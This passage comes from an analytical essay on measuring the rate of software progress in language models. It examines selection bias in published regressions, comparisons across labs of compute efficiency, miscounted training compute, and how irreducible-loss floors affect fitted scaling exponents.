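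Better software can also be a reason to spend more on compute. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* calls this the performance effect. If a better algorithm raises the performance a lab can expect from a large training run, the run becomes more profitable. The essay cites compute spending as evidence, since it grew more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving. But that is a trend over time, and the regression already allows for trends in both spending and algorithms. The selection coefficient concerns labs at the same date. The performance effect is plausible there too, but the spending trend is little evidence for it.

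The opposing argument is that a lab with better software can win with less data. Whitfill imagines Anthropic and xAI competing to release the best model. In this example, Anthropic's algorithms are so much better that it can beat xAI's model with a modest dataset, even if xAI uses a massive one. If Anthropic only wants to lead, it has no reason to use more data. Labs with better software would then use less data, so δ would be negative and the published estimates would be too high.

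At least one well-known model fits this pattern. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models, yet V3 performed at least as well as Meta's Llama 3 405B. If a sample contained only pairs like this one, compute would appear to have no effect. But one pair isn't enough to determine the sign for the whole industry.

A small extension of Whitfill's model helps to separate how labs behave from how much damage their behaviour does. Suppose that a lab's log data, measured from the trend, is kε + u. The number k describes how labs respond to having better software, and u covers everything else that affects their budgets, such as how much money investors gave them. If u is unrelated to ε, the definition of δ gives

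δ = k Var(ε)/(k² Var(ε) + Var(u))

A lab that stops training at a fixed loss has k = −1, since it cuts its data in exact proportion to its software advantage. If nothing else affected budgets, δ would also be −1 and the regression would fail. If u varies as much as ε, δ is −0.5. If the standard deviation of u is three times that of ε, δ is only −0.1. So labs could respond strongly to their own software and still cause little bias, provided that their budgets differ mostly for unrelated reasons. Large gaps in software quality make the bias worse only when they are related to budgets.

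The same formula shows that Whitfill's fourth condition is fairly mild. Whatever the value of k, δ stays above −1 if the variance of u is more than a quarter of the variance of ε.

### An old problem in production economics

Economists met this problem earlier, when they estimated production functions by comparing firms. A production function relates a firm's inputs, such as labour and machinery, to its output. The standard reference on the problem is Marschak and Andrews (1944), *Random Simultaneous Equations and the Theory of Production*. Firms know things about their own productivity that the economist doesn't, and they choose their inputs accordingly. As Brown and Conrad (1967) describe it in *The Influence of Research and Education on CES Production Relations*, Marschak and Andrews left differences in efficiency between firms among the random disturbances. Ho and colleagues' equation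 does the same with differences between labs.

Disturbances distort the estimate when a firm can foresee them and adjust its inputs. *Identification Properties of Recent Production Function Estimators* (Ackerberg, Caves and Frazer, 2015) uses farming as an example. A farmer knows the soil quality and expected rainfall and can plant accordingly, but can't adjust planting for an unexpected drought. Soil quality therefore distorts a regression of harvests on inputs, while the drought only adds noise. For an AI lab, software it has already tested in small runs is like soil quality. A surprise in the final training run is like the drought, because it comes too late to change the budget.

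In manufacturing, the direction of the bias is often clear. *On the Identification of Gross Output Production Functions* (Gandhi, Navarro and Rivers, 2018) finds that ordinary regression on data from Colombian and Chilean factories overstates the effect of intermediate inputs such as materials, which a firm can adjust quickly. One would expect this if more productive factories buy more of them. If AI labs behaved the same way, the fitted scaling exponent would be too high and the threefold estimate too low. But the exponent fitted to language models is well below the experimental one, which suggests that the bias runs the other way.

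A productive factory can usually sell more of what it makes, so it gains from expanding. Labs might differ, because a lab far ahead of its competitors may gain much less from improving a single model further. How much labs care about being ahead, compared with being as capable as possible, is therefore one of the main things that determine the sign.

Productivity can also be correlated with inputs because some firms close, even if firms never adjust their inputs. *The Dynamics of Productivity in the Telecommunications Equipment Industry* (Olley and Pakes, 1996) studied an industry that many firms had entered or left because of deregulation and new technology. Productivity influenced both how much of each input a firm used and whether it stayed in business. In lecture slides on the paper, Perla (2010) notes that these two effects work in opposite directions. Productive firms choose more inputs,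 which creates a positive correlation. But a firm with a lot of capital can survive a bad period that would close a smaller one, so the small firms that remain are unusually productive, which creates a negative correlation.

Published language models may have gone through a similar filter. Ho and colleagues took most of their sample from research papers. A group with a small dataset has little to publish unless its method is good, while a model trained on an unusually large dataset attracts attention even without a good method. The small-data models in the sample would then have better software than small-data models in general, and δ would be negative even if no lab had adjusted its budget to its software. This explanation is a conjecture that Whitfill doesn't discuss, but it doesn't require labs to hold back for lack of competition.

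Olley and Pakes solved this problem by inferring productivity from investment. If, among firms with the same capital, the more productive ones always invest more, an economist can work backwards from a firm's investment to its productivity and include that in the regression. This approach gave markedly different and more plausible coefficients than traditional methods. It would be hard to apply to AI labs because it assumes that better firms invest more, which is disputed for labs. It also assumes that productivity is the only hidden difference affecting investment, but a lab's spending depends on its investors too.

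Another remedy, which economists used in the 1950s and 1960s, is to give each firm its own constant, on the assumption that its advantage never changes. According to Ackerberg and colleagues, this has not worked well in practice and often produces unreasonably low estimates for capital. Griliches and Mairesse, in *Production Functions*, complain that researchers trying to escape the problem have relied on thinner and thinner slices of data, which makes other errors worse.

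Researchers can avoid this problem by taking the exponents from other data. In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) model the output of AI research as a product of computing hardware and researchers. They cite Marschak and Andrews's warning and take the exponents from national accounts, as Solow did. Research organisations in the United States spend about 80% of their value added on staff, which leaves an exponent of 0.20 for capital. But no accounts record how much of a fall in a model's loss is due to its training data, so a researcher who wants an independent estimate of the scaling exponent has to train models to get one.

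Whitfill therefore recommends experiments in which researchers assign compute or algorithms at random. The alternative is to find an instrument, meaning something that changes how much compute a lab uses without affecting the quality of its software. A delayed delivery of chips may not qualify, because a lab that is short of chips has a strong reason to make its software more efficient.

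## How different are the labs, and do those with better software use more compute?

The size of the bias depends on how much the labs' software differs and on whether the labs with better software use more compute or less. Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson of MIT give the most detailed measurements of these differences in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and found that some labs got many times more out of their compute than others. They have much less evidence on how much compute those labs use, but it tends to suggest that they use less, which would make the published rate too high.

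### A separate constant for each lab

Mertens and colleagues measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. A score can't rise above 100%, so they converted it to log-odds, ln(y/(1 − y)), where y is the share of correct answers after a correction for guessing. Then they fitted

log-odds = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀ C + period effect + developer effect + residual

The coefficient of 0.789 means that ten times more training compute raises a score from 30% to about 49%. The period effect measures progress that all labs share. The developer effect is a fixed effect for each of ten large labs and for three groups that cover all other developers. The residual is whatever is particular to one model.

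A developer effect of 0.789 is worth as much as ten times more compute, so any effect converts into a compute factor:

M = 10^(effect/0.789)

For Microsoft, 1.407/0.789 = 1.78 and M is about 61. The table converts all ten published effects this way. Each factor is relative to small developers outside the ten.

| Developer | Effect (standard error) | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 (0.070) | 62 |
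| Microsoft | 1.407 (0.086) | 61 |
| 01.AI | 1.071 (0.159) | 23 |
| xAI | 0.890 (0.745) | 13 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 (0.692) | 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 (0.663) | 8.7 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.667 (0.198) | 7.0 |
| Google | 0.627 (0.198) | 6.2 |
| Meta | 0.535 (0.278) | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 (0.224) | 2.3 |

The study's headline gap of up to 61-fold is therefore between a large company and the average small developer. The largest gap between two named labs is about 27-fold (62/2.3).

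The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, three of the labs that people most want to compare, are almost uninformative. OpenAI's standard error of 0.692 gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.55 to 2.16, or compute factors from 0.2 to 550, even if we treat the compute coefficient as exactly known.

Mertens and colleagues also use a Shapley decomposition to split the variation in scores among the causes. This method adds the causes to the regression in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit. The developer accounts for 14 to 34% of the variation, depending on which models they include. Compute accounts for 32% in the full sample and 45% among the large developers, while shared progress accounts for at most 10%.

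The remaining 32 to 47% is specific to the individual model. Among models from the ten large developers, one at the 90th percentile of this residual uses compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, after the regression removes the developer's average advantage. On MATH Level 5, a mathematics benchmark, this gap is 186-fold. The researchers suspect that some developers aimed specifically at mathematics, in which case part of the gap would reflect different priorities.

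Software quality can vary widely within one lab, as two examples from Meta show. Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick on the same day in April 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Scout took nearly twice as much compute as Maverick (4.1 × 10²⁴ operations against 2.2 × 10²⁴), yet scores it about three points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. A year later, Meta reported in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that it had rebuilt its training methods and could match Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. It based that figure on a scaling law fitted to small models. If the figure is right, Meta's software quality grew by at least ln 10 = 2.3 per year, about twice the rate implied by a threefold yearly gain (ln 3 = 1.1). A developer fixed effect can't represent this change because it stays constant over time.

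### The shared rate once labs may differ

Since Mertens and colleagues let labs differ, it is worth seeing what rate of progress their regression gives. The effect for the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, is 0.692 relative to the first, October 2022 to September 2023. This converts to a factor of 7.5. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so

g = ln 7.5 / 1.6 ≈ 1.24 per year, or 3.5-fold.

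There are several reasons to doubt that this supports the threefold estimate, even though it comes from different models, a different measure of capability and a regression that allows for differences between labs.

Progress in the sample wasn't steady. The effect for the middle period, October 2023 to June 2024, is 0.702, slightly higher than the 0.692 for the last period. Taken literally, these estimates mean that software improved about tenfold a year between the first two periods and then stopped improving. The standard errors (0.182 and 0.128) are large enough to allow for some growth in the second interval, but an annual rate averaged over such uneven progress is a poor basis for a forecast. One possible reason for the stall is that Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they had no data on the compute used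 while answering. By late 2024 some labs were putting their best new methods into those models.

Most of the models also have no constant for their own developer, because only 122 of the 809 come from the large developers. The other 85% or so share three constants, according to whether their developer's models are small, medium or large on average. The regression still makes the common-quality assumption within each of these three groups.

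The shared rate is lower and no longer statistically significant when the sample contains only large developers. The next table shows the same conversion for each version of the regression.

| Sample | Models | Compute coefficient | Last-period effect (standard error) | Factor, first to last period | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 809 | 0.789 | 0.692 (0.128) | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| Large developers | 122 | 0.885 | 0.307 (0.230) | 2.2 | 1.6 |
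| Large developers, lower half by compute | 61 | 1.096 | 0.257 (0.468) | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Large developers, upper half by compute | 61 | 0.467 | 0.799 (0.271) | 51 | 11 |

The annual factor ranges from 1.4 to 11. Much of this spread comes from dividing by the compute coefficient, which is more than twice as high in the lower half as in the upper half. Each half has 61 models, so chance may explain much of the difference. But the figure of 3.5 depends heavily on the small developers, for whom the regression controls least.

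Developer constants remove only lasting differences between labs. If a lab uses its best methods on its largest models, or saves them for small ones, software quality varies with compute within the lab, and the compute coefficient is wrong despite the constants. The residuals can't reveal this, because least squares always makes them uncorrelated with compute. So the 41-fold spread shows that models from one lab differ widely in efficiency, but not whether the efficient ones are large or small.

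### Miscounted compute

The estimates of all these factors depend on how much compute was used to train each model. Mertens and colleagues calculated this with the usual formula, 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For large closed models, they used parameter and token estimates from LifeArchitect.ai, and they describe those estimates as very uncertain. Their main conclusions didn't change when they left those models out.

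One of the doubtful figures is for DeepSeek-V3, an open model. The study lists it at 10^25.8 (6.3 × 10²⁵) operations, about 18 times Epoch AI's estimate of 3.4 × 10²⁴. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that only some of its parameters, 37 billion out of 671 billion, are active for each token. The ratio of those two numbers is also about 18, so the study probably counted all the parameters instead of only the active ones.

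This may explain why DeepSeek, a lab known for efficiency, comes last in the table. If the error affected all of its models equally and the other coefficients stayed fixed, the correct factor would be about 2.3 × 18 = 41. The true correction is probably smaller, because not every DeepSeek model has this design.

The study's most quoted conclusion is also sensitive to these counts. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of the performance of the best models to compute. The score rose from 30.2% for Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, to 84.6% for GPT-4.5, the best of the last, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed 2.9, and shared progress and OpenAI's advantage over Meta together added 1.0. The remaining difference was a residual of -1.3, because GPT-4.5 scored worse than the regression predicts for an OpenAI model of its size.

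The study estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained with 4 × 10²⁷ operations, while Epoch AI estimates 3.8 × 10²⁶. With Epoch AI's figure, compute grew about 470-fold between the two models, rather than nearly 5,000-fold, but still contributed most of the improvement (0.789 × log₁₀ 470 = 2.1 of the 2.5).

The result is different for DeepSeek-V3, which has the highest score, 73.2%, in the version of the study without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates. That score is 1.84 higher in log-odds than Llama 2 70B's. By Epoch AI's count, DeepSeek-V3 used only about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, which would contribute 0.789 × log₁₀ 4.2 = 0.49, or a little over a quarter of the rise. Correcting the data would also change the coefficient, so neither number is a proper re-estimate. Still, the claim that scale explains the frontier fits GPT-4.5 fairly well but DeepSeek-V3 badly.

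For some small models, the study's figures omit most of the relevant compute. The study lists Nvidia's Minitron 4B at 10^21.4 operations, enough to train a four-billion-parameter model on about 100 billion tokens, which is tiny by recent standards. Nvidia made the model by cutting down a larger one and retraining what was left, so the figure can't include the training of the original. Microsoft trained its small Phi models on large amounts of synthetic text, much of it written by stronger models, and the study doesn't count the compute used for those models either. Nvidia and Microsoft have the two highest factors in the table, probably in part because of this uncounted compute.

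Mertens and colleagues include teacher models and good datasets in their definition of "secret sauce", so counting their effects is consistent with that definition. But it changes how to interpret the factor of 61, because a lab could copy the recipe only if it also had a strong model to learn from.

The number of models also overstates how much independent evidence there is. The study's main source, the Hugging Face leaderboard, has 770 entries built on 211 base models, and each entry gets its base model's token count. Many entries are therefore differently tuned versions of the same trained model. They provide evidence about tuning but little about how compute affects capability.

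### Do the more efficient labs train with less compute?

Mertens and colleagues compared each developer's factor with the average compute of its models relative to other models released in the same period. Developers whose models used ten times as much compute had a factor 6.6 points lower, but the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant.

This can be roughly converted to the selection coefficient δ, the change in log software quality per log unit of compute. The average factor in the table of developers is about 19.8. A drop of 6.6 takes it to 13.2, which gives a δ of ln(13.2/19.8)/ln 10 = −0.18. The same drop from the median factor, which is just under 10, gives about −0.5. Earlier, a δ of −0.41 was enough to turn a measured threefold rate into no progress, so the result would matter a great deal if it were reliable.

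The relationship between labs' software quality and their compute isn't very reliable. It is based on only a handful of developers, and the highest software quality factors belong to companies that made mostly small models with help from larger ones. Errors in compute estimates also push the slope downwards by themselves. If a researcher overstates a model's compute tenfold, the model looks both larger and less efficient than it is. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.5 are probably both examples. The comparison also covers only differences between labs, while a regression without developer constants is also affected by differences between models from the same lab.

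The study does establish that even a weak relationship between software quality and compute would distort the estimated rate of software progress. The coefficient δ equals the correlation between log software quality and log compute, multiplied by the ratio of their standard deviations. The logs of the ten developer factors have a standard deviation of about 1.1. Models at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.2 for log compute if it is normally distributed. The ratio is about one half, so a correlation of only −0.2 would make δ about −0.1 and lower a threefold rate to about 2.3-fold. Differences between models within labs would add to this effect if they were also related to compute.

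Epoch AI's index allows another rough test, with better compute figures. The table lists eight non-reasoning models released between December 2024 and April 2025, close enough together that general progress matters little.

| Model | Developer | Training compute | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 9.3 × 10²³ | 130.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 132.7 |
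| Gemma 3 27B | Google | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 130.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 136.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 129.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 126.9 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 138.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 137.2 |

DeepSeek-V3 scores about as well as GPT-4.5 with roughly a hundredth of the compute. But when two models score the same, the one that used less compute must have the better software, so such pairs always show a negative relationship between software quality and compute. Whether the relationship is positive or negative overall depends on the whole group, including models with different scores.

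A straight line fitted to all eight models rises by 2.8 points for each tenfold increase in compute. To estimate δ, we also need the true slope, meaning the gain from compute with software held fixed. We can roughly estimate it from Meta's Llama 3.1 models. Their score rises by 8.4 points per tenfold increase in compute over the whole family, from 8 to 405 billion parameters, but by only 4.0 between the two largest. The fitted slope should equal the true slope times 1 + δ. With 8.4 as the true slope, δ is 2.8/8.4 − 1 = −0.67, and with 4.0 it is −0.30.

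Both values are large and negative, but they are fragile. The scores have error bars of several points, and nearly all the variation in compute comes from two models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, whose compute Epoch AI had to estimate from outside the labs. Among the other six models, those that used more compute tended to score slightly lower. The sample also leaves out labs that reveal too little for an estimate. If a missing model combined very large compute with very good software, including it would make the slope steeper and bring δ closer to zero.

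*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that base models often score lower than others trained with less compute, but that after further tuning, the best score achieved at each level of compute rises much more consistently as compute increases. A regression on average models could therefore show a strongly negative δ even if compute remained a good guide to what the best developers can achieve.

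The sample behind the threefold estimate ends in 2023, so it includes none of these models. Labs chose their compute budgets for different reasons then, and few could train on the output of a stronger model. A negative δ in 2025 makes a negative δ in the older sample more plausible, but doesn't establish how large it would be.

### Rich labs, poor labs and borrowed capability

Published arguments about which labs have better software mostly compare American labs, which have a lot of compute, with Chinese labs, which have less. In written testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan argued that export controls and scarce capital have forced Chinese companies to make up for missing compute with better algorithms and engineering. This is a reason to expect a negative δ.

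Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) questions whether a shortage of compute makes labs more inventive overall. A lab with little compute may be more willing to try a radical design, since it loses less when a run fails. But testing new ideas takes a lot of compute, and richer labs can also pay for more experienced researchers. OpenAI and Google, which were not short of compute, developed modern transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. The essay concludes that labs with more compute probably find new methods faster, if anything, which would make δ positive.

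The methods themselves may also help labs with large budgets more than labs with small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the gains it can account for grow with the scale of training. The MMLU-Pro study is only weak evidence for this. Its compute coefficient rises from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, as it would if newer methods worked better at scale, but the increase is well within the margin of error.

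Copying has the opposite effect. A lab can have a stronger model generate many answers and train its own model on them, which is usually called distillation. According to a guess in Epoch AI's essay, this could reduce the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of abilities, though probably not tenfold. The reduction can be far greater on single benchmarks. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller Qwen models, the reduction was several-fold on one science test and a factor of hundreds or more on a mathematics test.

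Chinese labs may have used distillation on a large scale. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese labs of collecting millions of exchanges with American models as training data. Distillation affects the estimated rate of software progress because it raises a model's score without adding to its recorded compute, so the regression counts it as better software. If labs with less compute rely on it more, δ becomes negative even if their researchers are no better than those at other labs.

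Recent compute figures for both groups are increasingly hard to get. Epoch AI's table of models up to May 2026 has no compute estimates for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The comparisons still possible point in the same direction as the earlier ones. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scores 148.2 and took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. OpenAI's GPT-5, released almost six months earlier, scores 150.0 and took perhaps eleven times as much. General progress of threefold a year would explain a factor of only 1.7 over six months. The rest could be due to better software at Moonshot, distillation or an error in the compute figure for GPT-5, which Epoch AI labels speculative.

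Such differences also exist between American labs. xAI's Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, nearly eight times as many as GPT-5, but scored about three points lower. According to Epoch AI's essay, Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size.

Journalists and analysts more often report how many months Chinese models are behind. According to Epoch AI, the average since 2023 is seven months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) puts the lag at 4.4 to 5.3 months for Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. A lag doesn't show whose software is better, because a lab can be behind for lack of either compute or software. scaling01 similarly argues that beating some American models on particular tests doesn't make the design of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, impressive if those models are no larger.

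We can infer the difference in software quality from the lag once we know the gap in compute. With training compute growing fivefold a year and software improving threefold, seven months of progress at the frontier multiplies effective compute by 15^(7/12), or about 4.9. If Chinese labs trained with a tenth of the compute of American labs at the same date, their software would have to be twice as good to be only seven months behind. If they trained with a third, their software would be about 40% worse. The same lag is therefore compatible with either sign of δ, and determining the sign requires compute figures that the leading labs no longer publish.

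## Could the true rate be nine times slower?

The true rate could be nine times slower, but the calculation that produces that figure doesn't show that it is. Whitfill compared a scaling exponent from controlled experiments with the much lower one that Ho and colleagues fitted. The two exponents describe different quantities, and if selection bias alone had caused the gap between them, AI software would have been getting worse every year. However, the estimated rate is so sensitive to the exponent that a much smaller error, less than twofold, would mean the true rate is nine times slower.

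### A simulation with real dates and dataset sizes

Whitfill used a simulation to see how large the bias could be. It kept the release dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' sample but replaced the losses with artificial ones, calculated from the one-input equation with a known exponent (β = 0.37) and a known rate of progress (g = 0.45 per year, about half the published rate). Each model also received a random software advantage or disadvantage, ε, which was unrelated to release date but correlated with the log of dataset size to a chosen degree. Whitfill then fitted the equation without ε, as a researcher who makes the common-quality assumption would, and did this 1,000 times for each correlation.

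The estimated rate was 0.165 per year when the correlation was 0.5, meaning that models with better software tended to have more data, and 0.93 when the correlation was −0.5. True progress of 1.57-fold per year therefore looked like 1.18-fold in the first case and 2.53-fold in the second. The second result is close to the 0.90 per year that Ho and colleagues' coefficients give for data. A moderate tendency for better labs to use less data could therefore make software appear to improve at the published rate when it actually improves half as fast.

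We can work out two further quantities from these results with the formula for the bias, ĝ = (g − δs)/(1 + δ). The two correlations are equal and opposite, so the two values of δ are too. That leaves two equations with two unknowns:

0.165 = (0.45 − δs)/(1 + δ) and 0.93 = (0.45 + δs)/(1 − δ)

The solution is δ = 0.25 and s = 0.95. Training data in the sample therefore grew at a rate of about 0.95, or 2.6-fold, per year. A correlation of ±0.5 corresponds to a selection coefficient of only about ±0.25, so a lab with ten times as much data as another has software 1.8 times better or worse.

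The results depend heavily on how much software quality varies between models, and Whitfill had no measurement of that. The simulation sets the standard deviation of ε to half the average of g(Y − Y₀), the progress made between the reference year and a model's release. If the average model came out seven years after the reference year, the standard deviation would be 0.5 × 0.45 × 7 = 1.6. A lab one standard deviation above the trend would then get almost five times as much out of each token as a lab on the trend. But the reference year is arbitrary, and choosing an earlier one would make the simulated labs more unequal even though the real labs would be the same.

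Whitfill warns that the results are sensitive to this choice and that readers shouldn't take the exact magnitudes too seriously. The next table shows why. We calculated the first and last rows from the same formula, using the fact that δ is proportional to the standard deviation of ε.

| Standard deviation of ε | Estimated rate, correlation 0.5 | Estimated rate, correlation −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of Whitfill's | 0.29 | 0.65 |
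| Whitfill's | 0.165 | 0.93 |
| Twice Whitfill's | −0.02 | 1.91 |

The true rate is 0.45 in every row. The simulation shows that the bias can be large, but we can't use it to find the real correlation, because Whitfill chose the correlations.

### Where the factor of nine comes from

Whitfill's other approach uses evidence from outside the sample. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models with nearly the same algorithms on different amounts of data, so differences in software couldn't distort the exponent. The corrected fit to their experiments gives an exponent of about 0.37, compared with Ho and colleagues' 0.04. We would expect Ho and colleagues' exponent to be too low if labs with better software used less data.

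The estimated rate of progress in using data is β_year/β. Whitfill keeps β_year at its published value and replaces the exponent:

0.036/0.040 = 0.90 per year, but 0.036/0.37 = 0.097 per year

The published exponent implies that each year labs got 2.5 times as much out of each token as the year before. The experimental exponent implies only 1.1 times as much, a rate of progress about nine times lower.

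Extending the argument to parameters changes the result little. The experimental exponent for parameters is 0.348, about five times Ho and colleagues' 0.068, so the parameter part of the rate falls from 0.06 to 0.01. The total rate then falls from 0.96 to 0.11 per year, still almost a factor of nine.

Whitfill calls the figure "very much a first-pass argument" in a footnote and adds that the two exponents could differ for many reasons besides selection bias. The factor of nine also changes with the data and fit used. Ho and colleagues later corrected their data and got an exponent of 0.030, which would raise the factor to twelve. The experimental exponent was 0.285 in Hoffmann and colleagues' original fit, and Besiroglu and colleagues got 0.452 instead of 0.366 when they included five unusual training runs that they otherwise excluded. Dividing 0.285 and 0.452 by 0.040 gives factors of seven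 and eleven.

In the 2026 survey for Epoch AI, Ho repeated the nine-fold figure and called the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of the 2024 paper. Ho still expected progress of several times a year, and didn't examine the two exponents.

Whitfill hasn't settled on the lower rate either. Three months after the note, Whitfill and coauthors gave a rough estimate of 3.5-fold a year in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, and noted that it closely matched Ho and colleagues' figure. They warned that their estimate of the effect of compute comes from only two model families and may not hold for others. Ho and Whitfill have since written together about whether AI systems that improve their own software could set off a rapid acceleration. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they argue that this debate rests on shakier data and assumptions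 than most people realise.

Other researchers still use the original number. In October 2026, Tadepalli set the rate of progress in an economic model using four estimates, including the 8.4-month halving time.

### Selection can't explain the whole gap

Whitfill's division corrects the exponent but not β_year, although selection distorts both. If labs with better software use less data, the published β_year is too high, and the true rate would be even lower than the result of his division.

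We can calculate how much lower, because selection doesn't change the total yearly fall in log loss. With the published coefficients and data growing at 0.95 per year, that total is 0.036 + 0.040 × 0.95 = 0.074, so loss fell by about 7% a year. If the true exponent were 0.37, the growth in data alone would have lowered log loss by 0.37 × 0.95 = 0.35, a fall of about 30% a year. Loss didn't fall nearly that fast, so worsening software would have had to cancel most of the gain:

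g = 0.074/0.37 − 0.95 = −0.75 per year

At that rate, software quality would have halved every eleven months. Labs in 2023 would have needed more than 800 times as much data as labs in 2014 to get the same result from the same number of parameters. This is absurd, so selection can't be the whole reason for the gap between 0.37 and 0.04.

The next table shows the same calculation for different values of δ, using g = ĝ + δ(ĝ + s) with ĝ = 0.90 and s = 0.95.

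| Selection coefficient δ | True exponent | True rate per year | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.90 | 2.5 |
| −0.10 | 0.044 | 0.71 | 2.0 |
| −0.25 | 0.053 | 0.44 | 1.5 |
| −0.43 | 0.070 | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| −0.49 | 0.078 | 0 | 1.0 |
| −0.89 | 0.37 | −0.75 | 0.5 |

If software didn't get worse, δ can't be below about −0.49 and the true exponent can't be above about 0.078, so selection could at most have halved the exponent. The simulation leads to a similar conclusion. At Whitfill's noise level, even a perfect negative correlation would make δ only about −0.51. That would lower an exponent of 0.37 to 0.18, so no correlation could bring it down to 0.04.

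But the table doesn't show that the published rate is right. If δ were −0.25, the fitted exponent would be too low by only 0.013, well within its margin of error, and the true rate would be half the estimate. For the true rate to be nine times slower, δ would have to be −0.43 and the true exponent 0.070, which is far below 0.37. So the nine-fold conclusion could be correct even though the argument for it fails.

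All of this relies on the one-input formula, so the limits are only approximate for Ho and colleagues' two-term equation.

### The two exponents measure different things

Most of the gap has a simpler explanation, which is that the two equations treat irreducible loss differently. Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law includes a floor, the irreducible loss E, and the exponent of 0.37 describes how quickly one part of the loss above that floor shrinks. Ho and colleagues' main equation has no floor, so its two terms have to account for all of the loss, including the part that no amount of data can remove. The same drop in loss is a smaller percentage of the whole loss than of the removable part.

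To compare like with like, we can use the experimental scaling law to calculate how much the total loss falls when data rises by one percent. This equals β multiplied by the data term's share of the loss. At 10¹⁰ tokens, with the usual 20 tokens per parameter, Besiroglu and colleagues' coefficients give

L = 1.817 + 0.455 + 0.458 = 2.730

The data term is 0.458/2.730 = 17% of the total loss, so 1% more data lowers the total by 0.366 × 0.17 = 0.061%. At 10¹¹ tokens, the data term is 9% of the total, and the same increase lowers the loss by 0.033%. These figures are on the same scale as 0.04.

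They are also more reliable than the exponent itself. The table repeats the calculation for all three published fits to Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments.

| Fit | Exponent β | Floor E | Fall in total loss at 10¹⁰ tokens | Fall in total loss at 10¹¹ tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.285 | 1.69 | 0.061% | 0.039% |
| Corrected | 0.366 | 1.82 | 0.061% | 0.033% |
| Corrected, with the five unusual runs | 0.452 | 1.89 | 0.063% | 0.027% |

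The exponents differ by a factor of 1.6, but the fits give nearly the same effect for one percent more data at 10¹⁰ tokens. A higher exponent comes with a higher floor, and the two nearly cancel out within the range of the experiments, but not outside it. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, studied four sets of scaling experiments, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data. For each set, they searched for curves that fitted at least as well as the one the standard procedure found, then extended these curves to 300 times the largest training compute in the data. For the same target loss, the predicted compute differed between curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. The experimental exponent is therefore a poor standard for judging other estimates, even though the experiments were well controlled.

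Exponents for compute show the effect of the floor even more clearly. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) collects these exponents from earlier work. Nearly all the studies that fit a curve without a floor get about 0.05, including OpenAI's early scaling laws and its results for GPT-3. Fits to Hoffmann and colleagues' data give 0.154 with a floor and about 0.05 without one. For the paper's own training runs, the exponent was 0.048 when the fit had a floor close to zero and 0.074 when the floor was about 1.05.

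Ho and colleagues considered this explanation and gave it little weight. When they added a floor to their equation, the exponents stayed at 0.040 and 0.068. But the fitted floor for WikiText-103 was zero to three decimal places, which is the same as having no floor, so it isn't surprising that the exponents didn't change. The 95% interval for the floor goes up only to 0.25, far below the experimental 1.8. This is evidence against a high floor, though a floor shows up clearly only when models come close to it, and most models in the sample were small.

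Their preferred explanation was the sample's limited range of scale. They plotted Hoffmann and colleagues' curve beside OpenAI's earlier one, which has a low exponent and no floor. The two curves had similar slopes over much of the range where most of the sample lies, and diverged outside it. It is therefore hard to tell from the sample whether the exponent is high with a floor or low without one. This fits well with the explanation based on the floor, since the two equations describe nearly the same slope in different ways.

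### A smaller gap remains

Accounting for the floor doesn't fully explain the gap, because Ho and colleagues' exponent also applies to only part of the loss. Their published constants for WikiText-103 give a parameter term of e^0.913 = 2.49 and a data term of e^0.771 = 2.16 for the smallest models in the reference year. The data term is 46% of the total, so one percent more data lowers the total loss by 0.040 × 0.46 = 0.019%. The experiments imply a reduction of 0.033 to 0.061%, which is 1.7 to 3.3 times as much.

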